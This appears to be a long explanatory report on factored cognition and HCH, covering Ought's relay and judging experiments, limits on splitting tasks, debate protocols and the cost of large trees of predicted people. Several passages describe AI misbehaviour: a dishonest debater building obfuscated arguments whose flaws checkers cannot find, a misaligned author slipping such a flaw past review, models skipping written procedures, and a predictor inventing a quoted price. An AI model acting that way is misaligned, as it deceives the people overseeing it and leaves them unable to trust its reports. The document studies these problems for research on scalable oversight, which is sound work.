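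### Does the record show how the answer was reached?

A written plan is useful for inspection only if the model follows it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied this with an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two forms of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered sub-questions in a single run. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the original question.

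| | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one run | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own. But it also made the final answer depend more on the written work and reduced the influence of the user's wrong suggestion. Answering the sub-questions in a single run did not reduce that influence, so the benefit seems to come from separating the calls.

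The middle row is good for inspection, but it has a drawback for reliability. If the final answer depends on the steps, someone reading the record is more likely to find the reason for a wrong conclusion. However, an error in one step is also more likely to change the answer, so there may be more wrong conclusions.

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) found a more blatant gap between the planned steps and what models did. They gave four models written business procedures, such as how to vet a company before taking it on as a customer. The models either saw the whole procedure at once or received it from a program that released one step at a time, waiting for a report before releasing the next. For vetting companies, when models saw the whole procedure, 31–49% of the right answers came from runs that had skipped it. Releasing single steps cut this to 0–8%.

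With single steps, the share of runs that followed the instructions across the procedures rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. A run counted as following them if it used at least half of the expected tools. When runs had to use all of the expected tools, two of the stronger models did slightly worse with single steps. The three stronger models also lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy, and the runs cost two to three times as much. The worst losses came in procedures with many branches, where a model needs to look ahead. In video classification, accuracy backed by the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 points.

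A faulty procedure did more harm when the models could see only one step. A customer service procedure told them to check whether a complaint needed escalating before checking whether it was already resolved. In a pilot, the models did 14 points worse when they saw single steps than when they saw the whole procedure. After an AI agent read the records and swapped the order of the checks, the gap shrank to 4 points. Because the steps were fixed, the models repeated the error consistently, which also made it easy to find.

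Hiding a chain's later steps also gives the predicted person less opportunity to write the earlier answers with a conclusion in mind. For example, a predicted planner wouldn't see that the last question will be "Should the council make buses free?"

### Templates with some freedom

Many working systems mix the two designs. In Roy and colleagues' system, the model reads the first 500 characters of a text and chooses the type of task from a menu, and the program does the rest of the planning. On one task, this system's accuracy was 48.3%. It fell to 41.2% when the program always assumed the same type, and to 24.1% when the model wrote the whole plan. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model more freedom, letting it write any sub-questions within a fixed loop. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) recommends scripts for repetitive work and full agents, which can use tools, where each item may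 need its own investigation.

For predicted people, a sensible mixture would be a form like those offices already use. On the form for the free-bus question, every planner could fill in the size of the city and the change in traffic, then add two further questions. The program would limit the number of levels and calls, and set which earlier answers each new step may read. A planner who noticed that the new passengers used to walk could ask about drivers, but couldn't redirect the whole investigation to fuel prices. A form with a few blank lines is also an ordinary human document, so it gives the predictor little evidence that an AI is involved.

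A real person could approve the extra questions before the program runs them. If 100 steps add two questions each, reading them at ten seconds each would take about 33 minutes, much less time than reading all the work. This would catch most attempts to change the subject, though it wouldn't catch a bad answer to a good question.

Reviewers need real work to do, though. Shi and colleagues tested a system in which a Gemini model divided the task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to a person. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. Across all the questions, people were slightly more accurate with this help, but on those that Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the help caused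 the difference. Still, a good prediction of a reviewer would include any tendency to accept an existing answer, so it is safer to ask the predicted reviewer for an answer before showing the existing one.

Developers can also keep the program fixed during a run and revise it between runs. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), an AI agent makes these revisions, using the records and results of earlier runs. This makes the plan more flexible without letting a single step redirect a run in progress. But it would be a strange choice for a chain meant to avoid relying on an AI's judgement, because the agent's plan would shape every step of the next run. Ought's developers made these revisions by hand, and a chain's developers could too.

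## What happened when real people worked in short, separated steps?

In 2018 and 2019, Ought tested factored cognition with participants who each worked briefly on one piece of a problem, usually knowing little about the rest. These experiments are the closest test of the structure behind a chain of predicted steps, using real people instead of predictions. Participants solved only a few of the problems they were given, and did so slowly. The experiments were small, and researchers disagree about how much to conclude from them.

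### What each person could see

In a 2018 talk, Ought called each person's place in the tree a workspace. There, the person sees only their own question and the replies to any sub-questions. A short time limit stops anyone from building up an understanding of the problem that isn't written down.

Ought's *Patchwork* is a command-line test bed for HCH. It shows the user a question, a scratchpad and any sub-questions asked so far, with the answers hidden behind pointers, as in strong HCH. The user can ask another sub-question, rewrite the scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. If the user passes on an answer without opening it, that answer may turn out to be a failure. In the documentation's example, a person is asked to multiply seven by "I can't answer that question".

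Patchwork reuses a person's earlier action when the same screen appears again, on the assumption that the person would do the same thing. But real people remember what they have seen and change their minds. A predictor fits the assumption better, because the output of each call depends only on the input text and on chance.

A later prototype, Affable, automated work by reusing recorded actions. Ought found that after a person had worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, Affable could evaluate any other expression in it. The structure can therefore run any program, like strong HCH. The talk left open whether people working in short steps could come up with the right program.

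By July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal tests with single users. The larger experiments used two web apps, Mosaic for trees and Relay for chains. Later experiments asked people to judge answers instead of producing them.

| Experiment | The work | What one person could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic sessions, 2018 | Answering reading-test questions | One question and the replies to its sub-questions | Usually 90 seconds |
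| Relay, 2018 | Solving programming puzzles | The puzzle and all earlier notes and code | 10 minutes |
| Album reviews, 2019 | Choosing the honest answer of two | The two answers and the experts' replies | 650 characters |
| Film reviews, reported in 2020 | Judging one step of an argument | That step, with its evidence and rebuttals | About 400 to 600 characters |

### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

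Mosaic's first multi-user experiments were seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. A person working alone needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours with the work split up, so they finished only a few.

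Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write might work better. Participants also never settled on shared conventions, such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use. To avoid spending hours on easy branches, Ought added "oracles", people with all the background and unlimited time. They answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative about whether splitting up questions could work.

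The organisation tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected this group to become reliable at SAT questions with more practice and more time per question, but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Ten minutes each

The relay experiment ran from September to November 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and programming. The next player, who had not seen the earlier work, took over the shared notes and code. A chain ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

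One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. (For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.) A player might notice that if *w*(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to make *n* from numbers no larger than *m*, then

*w*(*n*, *m*) = *w*(*n*, *m* − 1) + *w*(*n* − *m*, *m*)

The first term counts the sums that don't use *m*, and the second counts those that do. The next player could turn this rule into code and calculate *w*(100, 99) without knowing what the puzzle was. Factored cognition needs handovers like this, but someone has to find the rule and write it down within ten minutes.

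Ought counted 98 people who signed up and 281 turns on 40 puzzles, for a total of about 47 hours. A later count gives 103 players and 48 hours. The players solved four puzzles. This is a poor result, but it isn't a fair measure of how often the method fails, because many puzzles received little work. The average puzzle received only about 70 minutes in total, and 15 had fewer than five turns, while the organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone, though they had not compared the two rigorously.

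Individual chains went very differently:

- On *Prize Strings*, players built quickly on each other's work and had the right answer after three turns.
- On *Empty Chairs*, seven players made real progress on the mathematics but didn't finish.
- On *A Scoop of Blancmange*, 13 turns produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.
- On *Pandigital Step Numbers*, 41 players in a row failed to solve the puzzle. The code had to keep track of which digits a number had used, and one line failed to mark the first digit. The mistake was still there at the end, after nearly seven hours of work.

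One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the full puzzle.

Players also worked out some remedies themselves. They labelled notes that later players could skip, and some spent their turn tidying up and listing next steps. Ought reports that people needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of getting as far as they could themselves. It also warns that some players could not have solved such puzzles even with unlimited time, so splitting the work may not explain every failure.

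### From doing the work to judging it

In March 2019 Ought switched to experiments in which people split up the job of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task had required enormous trees of subtasks. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and it also gives developers a score they can use to train a model that can't imitate people exactly.

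In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the music without reading the whole review. Two experts who had read it gave different answers, one honestly and the other to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one started a new contest in which a different judge chose between the experts' replies. Any quotation from the review had to be genuine, so there was some solid evidence at the bottom of this tree of contests.

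Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies relied on quirks of the game or of album reviews. Christiano and a colleague suggested a more general strategy: ask the experts what procedure the judge should use, then follow it. Ought thought this and three other strategies were promising but that none was sufficient.

The trees were still too large. One had 42 sub-questions and 195 separate assignments shared among 22 people, and it had no final answer after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the others. This made it possible to finish a game but left most of the tree untested.

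### Judging arguments by parts

The last of these experiments used shorter arguments and fixed their structure in advance. Ought (2020) gave an expert a film review by Roger Ebert and asked for a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the longest version, a few sub-claims supported the main claim and quotations supported each sub-claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

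Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Judges of the top step assumed the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step. The experimenters accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The arguments had one to five steps. The main analysis covers 49 of them, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only a claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true, for both true and false claims. For the results in the next table, the experimenters set each version's passing mark to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. Two versions include 51 claims.

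| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method was right more often than the 51% that rejecting every claim would have achieved, so it could detect some bad arguments. If the passing mark had been fixed beforehand, chance would produce a split as uneven as the one in the bottom row only about once in 570 tries. But the experimenters chose the marks after seeing the data, which makes the result much weaker evidence. The longer arguments did only slightly better than the simple ones, so the experiment provides little evidence that adding levels helps.

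The main problem was that judges disagreed widely about which steps were valid. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The outcome therefore depended on how the experimenters combined the estimates. One rule, which was nearly the same as requiring every judge to give at least 29%, was right 67% of the time. Another applied a 50% threshold to the 25th percentile, a quarter of the way up the ranked estimates, and was right just under 60% of the time. If four judges give a step 20%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the first rule rejects it and the second accepts it. If they give 40%, 45%, 90% and 95%, the results are reversed.

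Many mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations referred to them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Elsewhere the review showed that they were adults and that one was a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the rebuttal had room for only 200. Ought estimates that in similar cases a reader would give the claim a probability above 60% after seeing only the quotation, but below 10% after reading the whole review.

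Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that got through when the experimenters used the 25th percentile.

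Ought hoped that arguments with five levels would eventually be more reliable than those with two. If every step has to pass, this would require much better judging. The two-level arguments averaged about 4.2 steps. With the same branching, a five-level argument would have about 150 steps. Judges would have to pass about 99.5% of the valid steps in such an argument to accept a true claim even half the time.

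Ought lists other reasons for caution. The experts who wrote the claims were its own employees, who knew the experiment's purpose and were told to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. Many participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgements from people who said this had influenced them.

### Two readings of the results

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) thinks the relay experiment turned out as anyone with experience of companies should have expected. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't fit *Prize Strings*, where players did build on earlier work.

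Wentworth takes his main evidence from ordinary work. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer. People have had strong financial reasons to find better ways to divide work for centuries, yet he sees no good general solution. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets split some work very well, but a plan to solve alignment this way could fail because of a single part of the problem that people can't split. He called the argument a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions and said his considered view was more favorable.

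Others reply that the experiments were too limited to support such a broad conclusion. The trees were tiny, most relay players had little practice, and nobody had given them a good procedure to follow. Ought described the 2018 work as exploratory and not meant to provide substantial evidence either way. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2022, its staff recalled that when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or the task was unsuitable.

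A more hopeful researcher had predicted much of the relay result before anyone played. He expected that a puzzle he could solve in about five hours would take more than 250 hours in ten-minute turns. A 45-minute puzzle seemed more feasible to him, perhaps because the fifth player would just solve it alone. He thought copies of one model would have advantages over office workers, because they would have no rival ambitions and developers could work out a good procedure once for all of them. Wentworth agreed about procedures but wanted someone to test this on people. He doubted that good intentions would help much, because he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared aims.

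A commenter supported that point with an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but still spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They saved most of that time by letting people do as they liked, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Even honest people with similar aims find it hard to learn how much a decision burdens someone else.

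Supporters and critics both expected the relay to go badly, so its failure shouldn't change either side's mind much. It is better evidence about untrained strangers with ten minutes each than about a practised team with a good procedure. The critics have a stronger point about the programme as a whole, because a safety plan that depends on splitting up hard thinking needs evidence that people can do this reliably, and two years of experiments didn't provide it. Ought ended the experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that uses language models to support reasoning, so nobody found out whether larger trees and trained participants would have done better.

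### What carries over to predicted people

Lost context is as much of a problem for a predicted person as for a real one. A predicted judge who sees only the words "rich kids" lacks the same facts as a real one, so an accurate prediction will include the real judge's mistake. Bugs can also survive many handovers, because each new author has to decide which earlier work to trust.

Some of the difficulty of handing over work remains when the people are predicted. If a user gives a predicted programmer ten pages of notes and ten minutes, a faithful prediction will show the programmer barely finishing the reading. The user can reduce this problem by giving the predicted programmer an afternoon without anyone having to wait that long, whereas real participants would have needed four free hours. Longer steps also mean fewer handovers, but more of the reasoning then happens within each step and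 less in the exchanges between steps, where people can inspect it.

Fatigue and recruitment aren't problems for a predictor, except for any tiredness it attributes to the author it is predicting. Separate calls carry no memory of other parts of the same argument, so a user can isolate the steps more strictly than Ought could. The user also wouldn't have to wait for 22 people to find time for 195 assignments. The resources needed for large trees therefore have to be estimated separately for a predictor.

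Practice is harder to replace, because relay players needed several turns to learn how to leave useful work for the next person. A predictor doesn't learn from one call to the next, so the user would have to describe someone who already had this skill. Very few people have practised working this way, and the predictor's training data may include little of what they wrote. It would probably do better at predicting people who hand over work as part of their jobs, such as nurses changing shifts or engineers taking over a repair.

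Predicted judges might also disagree less than Ought's participants did, since digital twins varied less than the people they represented. The outcome would then depend less on how a program combines their estimates, but less disagreement could also remove a safeguard. The rules that worked best on the film reviews gave nearly all the weight to the most sceptical judge, and a group of similar predictions may not include a sceptical one.

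## Which tasks resist being split into human-sized steps?

Some of the failed chains in Ought's relay might have succeeded with practice and a better procedure. But some tasks would be hard to split even among well-trained workers. They may need a long series of thoughts in a fixed order, produce more at each stage than fits in a note, require years of study, or depend on facts nobody has collected.

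### Three-month researchers and six-month work

In 2025, a discussion under the post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* raised two of these limits. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the post's author proposed building an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months, using Yudkowsky as the example. Many copies of this simulation would together produce what he would produce in six months. They would also create and check a simulator of the six-month Yudkowsky, whose copies would do the same for twelve months, and so on up to many decades (eight doublings turn three months into 64 years).

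The proposal is iterated amplification with a simulated person in place of a live one. Its author argued that each doubling of the simulated working time takes the simulation only slightly beyond what it can already do faithfully. Ten copies of a simulated Yudkowsky, given three months each, could probably tell whether a simulation of him working for six months was as competent as he would be. Errors might build up, but faithful copies would watch for them, perhaps by keeping a varied population of copies that fail in different ways.

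A commenter called splitting tasks into human-sized steps "very blatantly not viable-in-general". Some computations don't get much faster when more copies share the work. If the copies take turns instead, everything they learn has to pass through a narrow channel from one copy to the next. The commenter added that Ought had tried roughly this in its experiments and failed.

The author replied that the scheme was probably far from the best one and was meant only to show how safety could survive several handoffs if the models weren't badly misaligned. The author expected developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then add some fine-tuning with human oversight. The author thus concedes most of the objection about ability, and the remaining claim about safety holds only if the copies can do the work.

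### Work that has to happen in order

In a treasure hunt, each clue gives the location of the next. A hundred players finish no sooner than one fast player, because nobody can look for the seventh clue before somebody has read the sixth. Computer scientists call the length of a computation's longest sequence of steps that each depend on the one before its serial depth. They generally believe that, for many useful computations, extra workers can't reduce this depth much.

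Suppose a six-month project includes four months of work that must be done in order. No number of researchers working in parallel could finish the project in three months, because the ordered work alone takes four.

The commenter allowed one exception, for anyone with exponential resources. A yes-or-no question about some known facts can always be answered in two stages. A separate worker checks each possible combination of facts against the real one, and then someone reads off the answer listed beside the match. Twenty yes-or-no facts would require about a million workers, and 300 would require more workers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

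In the tree of 10,101 people with 15 minutes each, the longest run of consecutive thought depends on when people ask their questions. If everyone sends out all their questions at once, it lasts 45 minutes, 15 for each level. If everyone waits for each reply before asking the next question, nearly all of the 2,500 hours of thought can happen in sequence, but every result has to reach the next person through somebody's notes.

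A chain is serial, so it can in principle reach any depth. Keeping runs apart makes an AI author less likely when the requests are ambitious, but it also rules out the long sequences these tasks need.

### What a handover leaves out

Suppose a surveyor visits 1,000 bus stops and learns whether a wheelchair user can board at each one. The answers follow no pattern, and the handover note has room for only 100 of them. The next worker then has to answer a question about one stop, chosen at random. Copying out 100 answers and guessing the rest gives the right answer 55% of the time. A cleverer code could put a little information about every stop into the same space, but no code can be right more often than the value of *p* above one half that satisfies

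1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) = 100 / 1,000

which is about 68%. If the surveyor had known which stop mattered, a single word would have been enough.

Pointers, as in strong HCH, solve this problem because the surveyor can write down all 1,000 answers and pass on a label for the list. They don't help with things that nobody wrote down. A planner who has spent three months on a city's traffic data has rejected dozens of ideas, half suspects several others, and can't yet say which will matter. The planner still remembers all of this in the fourth month, whereas a new predicted planner would have only the text to work from.

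Writing longer notes helps until reading them takes up the whole step, as sometimes happened in the relay. Longer steps would leave more time for this, but they are harder to inspect. How much is lost in a handover therefore depends on the task. Little is lost when someone can say in advance what the next person needs, as with the number of days on which the family would miss its car. In research, there is often no point at which someone can say this, because the investigator doesn't yet know what the question will turn out to be.

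### Steps too small for judgement

The commenter foresaw a way around both problems, which is to have each simulated researcher act as a single logic gate. A logic gate is a component that turns one or two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. One instruction is enough:

*If both notes in front of you say yes, write no. Otherwise, write yes.*

Enough people following this rule, connected in the right way, could carry out any computation that a digital circuit can. Each person would pass on only one word, and no step would require any study.

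But a decent person and a dishonest one would write the same word. A chain is supposed to be safe because its predicted authors are decent, and in this arrangement their decency has no effect on the output. The commenter concludes, as Yudkowsky did from the Chinese room, that joining safe parts doesn't generally make a safe whole.

Larger steps restore the judgement that smaller steps lose. A planner with a month to study free buses might notice that the council wants an excuse to close the route to the hospital, and could say so. But a month's work is much harder to predict faithfully than an hour's, and a predictor would probably give it lower odds of appearing as one finished piece.

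A middle step size could still work despite this dilemma. Someone pricing car insurance needs less than an hour, and could still notice that the customer doesn't own the car. But a chain needs both ability and safety at the same step size, which may differ from task to task, so evidence for each at different sizes can't be combined. The proofs that HCH can compute almost anything use tiny steps, while the reasons to trust a decent person apply to steps in which that person understands what the work is for.

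### Understanding that takes years

One early objection to HCH was that a person can't become fluent in calculus in a single day. Predicted people have an advantage here because the user can describe an author who finished a physics degree ten years ago. The predictor was trained on a great deal of writing by such people, so the predicted author starts the step having already studied calculus.

Describing an expert to the predictor works only for subjects that people have already learned. Suppose the first 500 steps of a chain develop a new branch of mathematics that a good mathematician would need a year to absorb, and the person predicted at step 501 has only an afternoon. The user could describe someone who has spent a year studying the notes, but no such person has ever written anything. The predictor would have to infer what that person would have learned, which may be as hard as the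 original problem. The user could instead train a new model on the notes, but then the predictor would no longer be fixed.

Experts also know things they can't fully explain. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check. For example, a transport planner might look at a draft timetable and say that it will collapse by half past eight every morning. The planner can point to a tight turnaround and a busy junction, but those reasons alone wouldn't justify such confidence, much of which comes from having watched forty other timetables fail.

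The same gap can appear between a model and the people checking it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short in terms an AI can judge can be far too long to write out in terms a human can judge. For example, if the human version grows with the cube of the AI version, 1,000 steps become a billion. A chain that allows only human-sized steps would have to use the longer version.

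### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Perhaps a group of three-month researchers only needs to check six months of work, rather than produce it. Checking is often easier, but it is limited by what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. They were testing debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue about an answer and narrow their dispute until a human can settle it. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake.

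Suppose a debater claims that 2,491 is prime and offers two supporting statements: it has no factor from 2 to 25, and none from 26 to 49. The second is false, because 2,491 is 47 × 53, and anyone can discover this with a few minutes of division. For a number with 617 digits, a fast test can show that factors exist without revealing what they are. An honest opponent then knows that one of the two statements is false but can't say which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, almost every statement an inspector picks will be true.

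Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is harder than testing. The physics questions in their experiments were more worrying. A debater could pick a sub-claim that was probably true if the answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong, argue from it, and repeat. Honest arguments on the same questions could look much the same. Two honest argument trees had about 30 points each when less than half filled in, and the sharpest disagreement at the bottom was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident.

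They concluded that people might be able to trust an argument only if random checking would find any flaw in it, and that this could limit iterated amplification as well as debate. In a chain of well-meaning predicted people, nobody sets out to write an argument with a flaw that random checking would miss. But a single misaligned author might, and a program that keeps whichever report a reviewer finds most convincing could select one by accident.

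Debate researchers have since found a partial answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one AI splits a claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability of being true. If the second AI knows that one of ten parts is false but not which one, it can give each a 90% chance of being true. The first AI can't win much by attacking any of these estimates, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, so it could fail on a particular one.

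*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method whose guarantee covers every question. Alice, the first debater, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the second, can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never needs to know where the flaw is. The debate then continues about that sub-claim, and finally a human judges a single statement.

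Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 are bad, so Bob will find a bad one at least 26% of the time by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single bad study would overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. In the table, each study's soundness depends on 99 smaller points with the same majority, and each of those depends on 99 more.

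| Sub-claims Alice counts in her favour, out of 99 | Errors needed to reverse the result | Chance that one pick finds an error | Chance of reaching a false statement after three levels | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 9.5% | 31 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 1.7% | 174 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.0008% | About 374,000 |

The full tree has 970,299 statements at the bottom, so the saving in the first two rows is very large. In general, if ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is at each level, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after *d* levels. Li and colleagues prove that no method that can only ask for human judgements, without looking inside them, can do fundamentally better.

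This rejects some true claims along with the false ones. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 lemmas has a sensitivity of 1,000, and Alice would lose even if every lemma were right. In mathematics that may not matter much, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Li and colleagues add that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is slightly wrong. That is good advice about studies of a drug, but it is less help to someone arguing that a new AI system is safe, since one overlooked way of failing may make the conclusion false and the argument can't always be made more robust.

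### Facts that nobody has collected

A tree of ten thousand planners can't work out by reasoning alone how drivers in a particular city would respond to free buses. They can learn more from existing surveys and compare other cities, but eventually the remaining answers all fit the evidence equally well, and somebody has to run a trial to choose between them.

Weather forecasting is a clear case because small errors grow. If an error doubles every two days, making the original measurements about a thousand times more precise would add only 20 days of useful forecast, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Once the forecaster has used everything in the old measurements, thinking harder about them doesn't extend the forecast at all.

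When a step needs outside information, a predictor may invent it. A real person who needs the price of insurance can phone the insurer, but a predicted person might write "I rang this morning and they quoted £700" when nobody rang. A careful worker would put a line like that in the notes, so the predictor produces one too. Later steps would then use the figure as evidence. The user therefore has to find the places where a person would look something up, stop the chain there, and supply the real answer.

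### Can anything be amplified without limit?

AI companies have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, asked what this implies for iterated amplification. If models trained on nearly everything people have written still can't improve themselves indefinitely by reasoning in repeated rounds, the cause might be a limitation of the models, of human reasoning (in which case HCH would never have worked), or of reasoning itself.

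One commenter attributed the difficulty partly to a deficiency in language models that developers can fix, and partly to the limits of reasoning itself, which HCH runs into because thought can't replace evidence and looking often takes far less effort than deducing. The same person pointed out that reinforcement learning already contains a kind of amplification, since a model works something out slowly and training then teaches it to get there faster. Someone else agreed, but thought that searching a very large space also takes a good sense of which paths are promising. Examples from mathematics and programming might teach a model that sense up to the human range and somewhat past it. Another reply returned to handovers between separate workers, who exchange only answers, whereas one person who thinks for longer keeps their intuitions about the problem.

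Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. One test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts a success if any attempt is right. Suppose that before this training, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and that afterward it has a 90% chance on one and no chance on the other. With a single attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the untrained model 5%. With 100 attempts, the untrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one. Such a result could mean that training made the model concentrate on answers it could already find.

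A comment quoted under *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* gives a reason to doubt that reading. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would succeed 82% of the time, which in practice is a new ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that this training encourages correct reasoning, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

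The companies' choice is weak evidence against HCH. A program that marks answers gives a model feedback that a person reasoning alone doesn't have, and Li and colleagues count such rewards among the main causes of recent progress, including new mathematical research. A company with that feedback has little reason to build a tree of simulated people, whether or not the tree would work. The choice is more relevant to problems where no program can mark the answer, because reinforcement learning loses that advantage there.

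## What does the full tree cost, and what does distilling it give up?

Even a task that people can divide well may need an enormous number of steps. Predicted people avoid the delays of waiting for volunteers, as Ought had to, but the user pays for every call. At current prices, a tree five levels deep would cost a few thousand dollars, which many projects could afford, but one nine levels deep would cost tens of millions. Distillation removes nearly all of this cost by training a model to give the tree's answers directly. But it is much less clear that the resulting model still predicts a person, which was the reason for building the tree.

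### The price of a tree

If each step above the bottom asks *b* sub-questions and the tree has *d* levels below the top, the number of calls is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1)

With *b* = 10 and *d* = 5, that is 111,111 calls. At 2,000 tokens each, they use about 222 million tokens.

Suppose a typical call reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500. In late November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same rates for the model it is named after. A call to either model therefore costs 3.2 cents. A call to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much.

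| Levels below the top | Calls | Price with Astra or Fable | Price with Sol | Human work at 15 minutes a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,111 | $36 | $9 | 278 hours |
| 5 | 111,111 | $3,556 | $889 | 13 years, full-time |
| 7 | 11.1 million | $356,000 | $89,000 | 1,335 years |
| 9 | 1.1 billion | $36 million | $8.9 million | 134,000 years |

These models are trained assistants, not plain predictors, so the prices are only a guide. A step in which a planner thinks on paper for an afternoon might take 20,000 tokens and cost ten times as much, and a three-way vote at every step would triple the total cost. Using one call to write the sub-questions and another to combine the replies adds only about 10%, because the 100,000 steps at the bottom have no sub-questions.

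The tree can run quickly if each step sends out all its sub-questions at once. The longest series is then 11 calls, with five on the way down, one at the bottom and five on the way back up. At ten seconds a call, that takes less than two minutes if the company can run 100,000 calls at the same time. If each step waits for a reply before asking its next question, nothing runs in parallel. Every step above the bottom needs ten calls to ask its questions and one to reach a conclusion, so the tree takes 222,221 calls and nearly 26 days.

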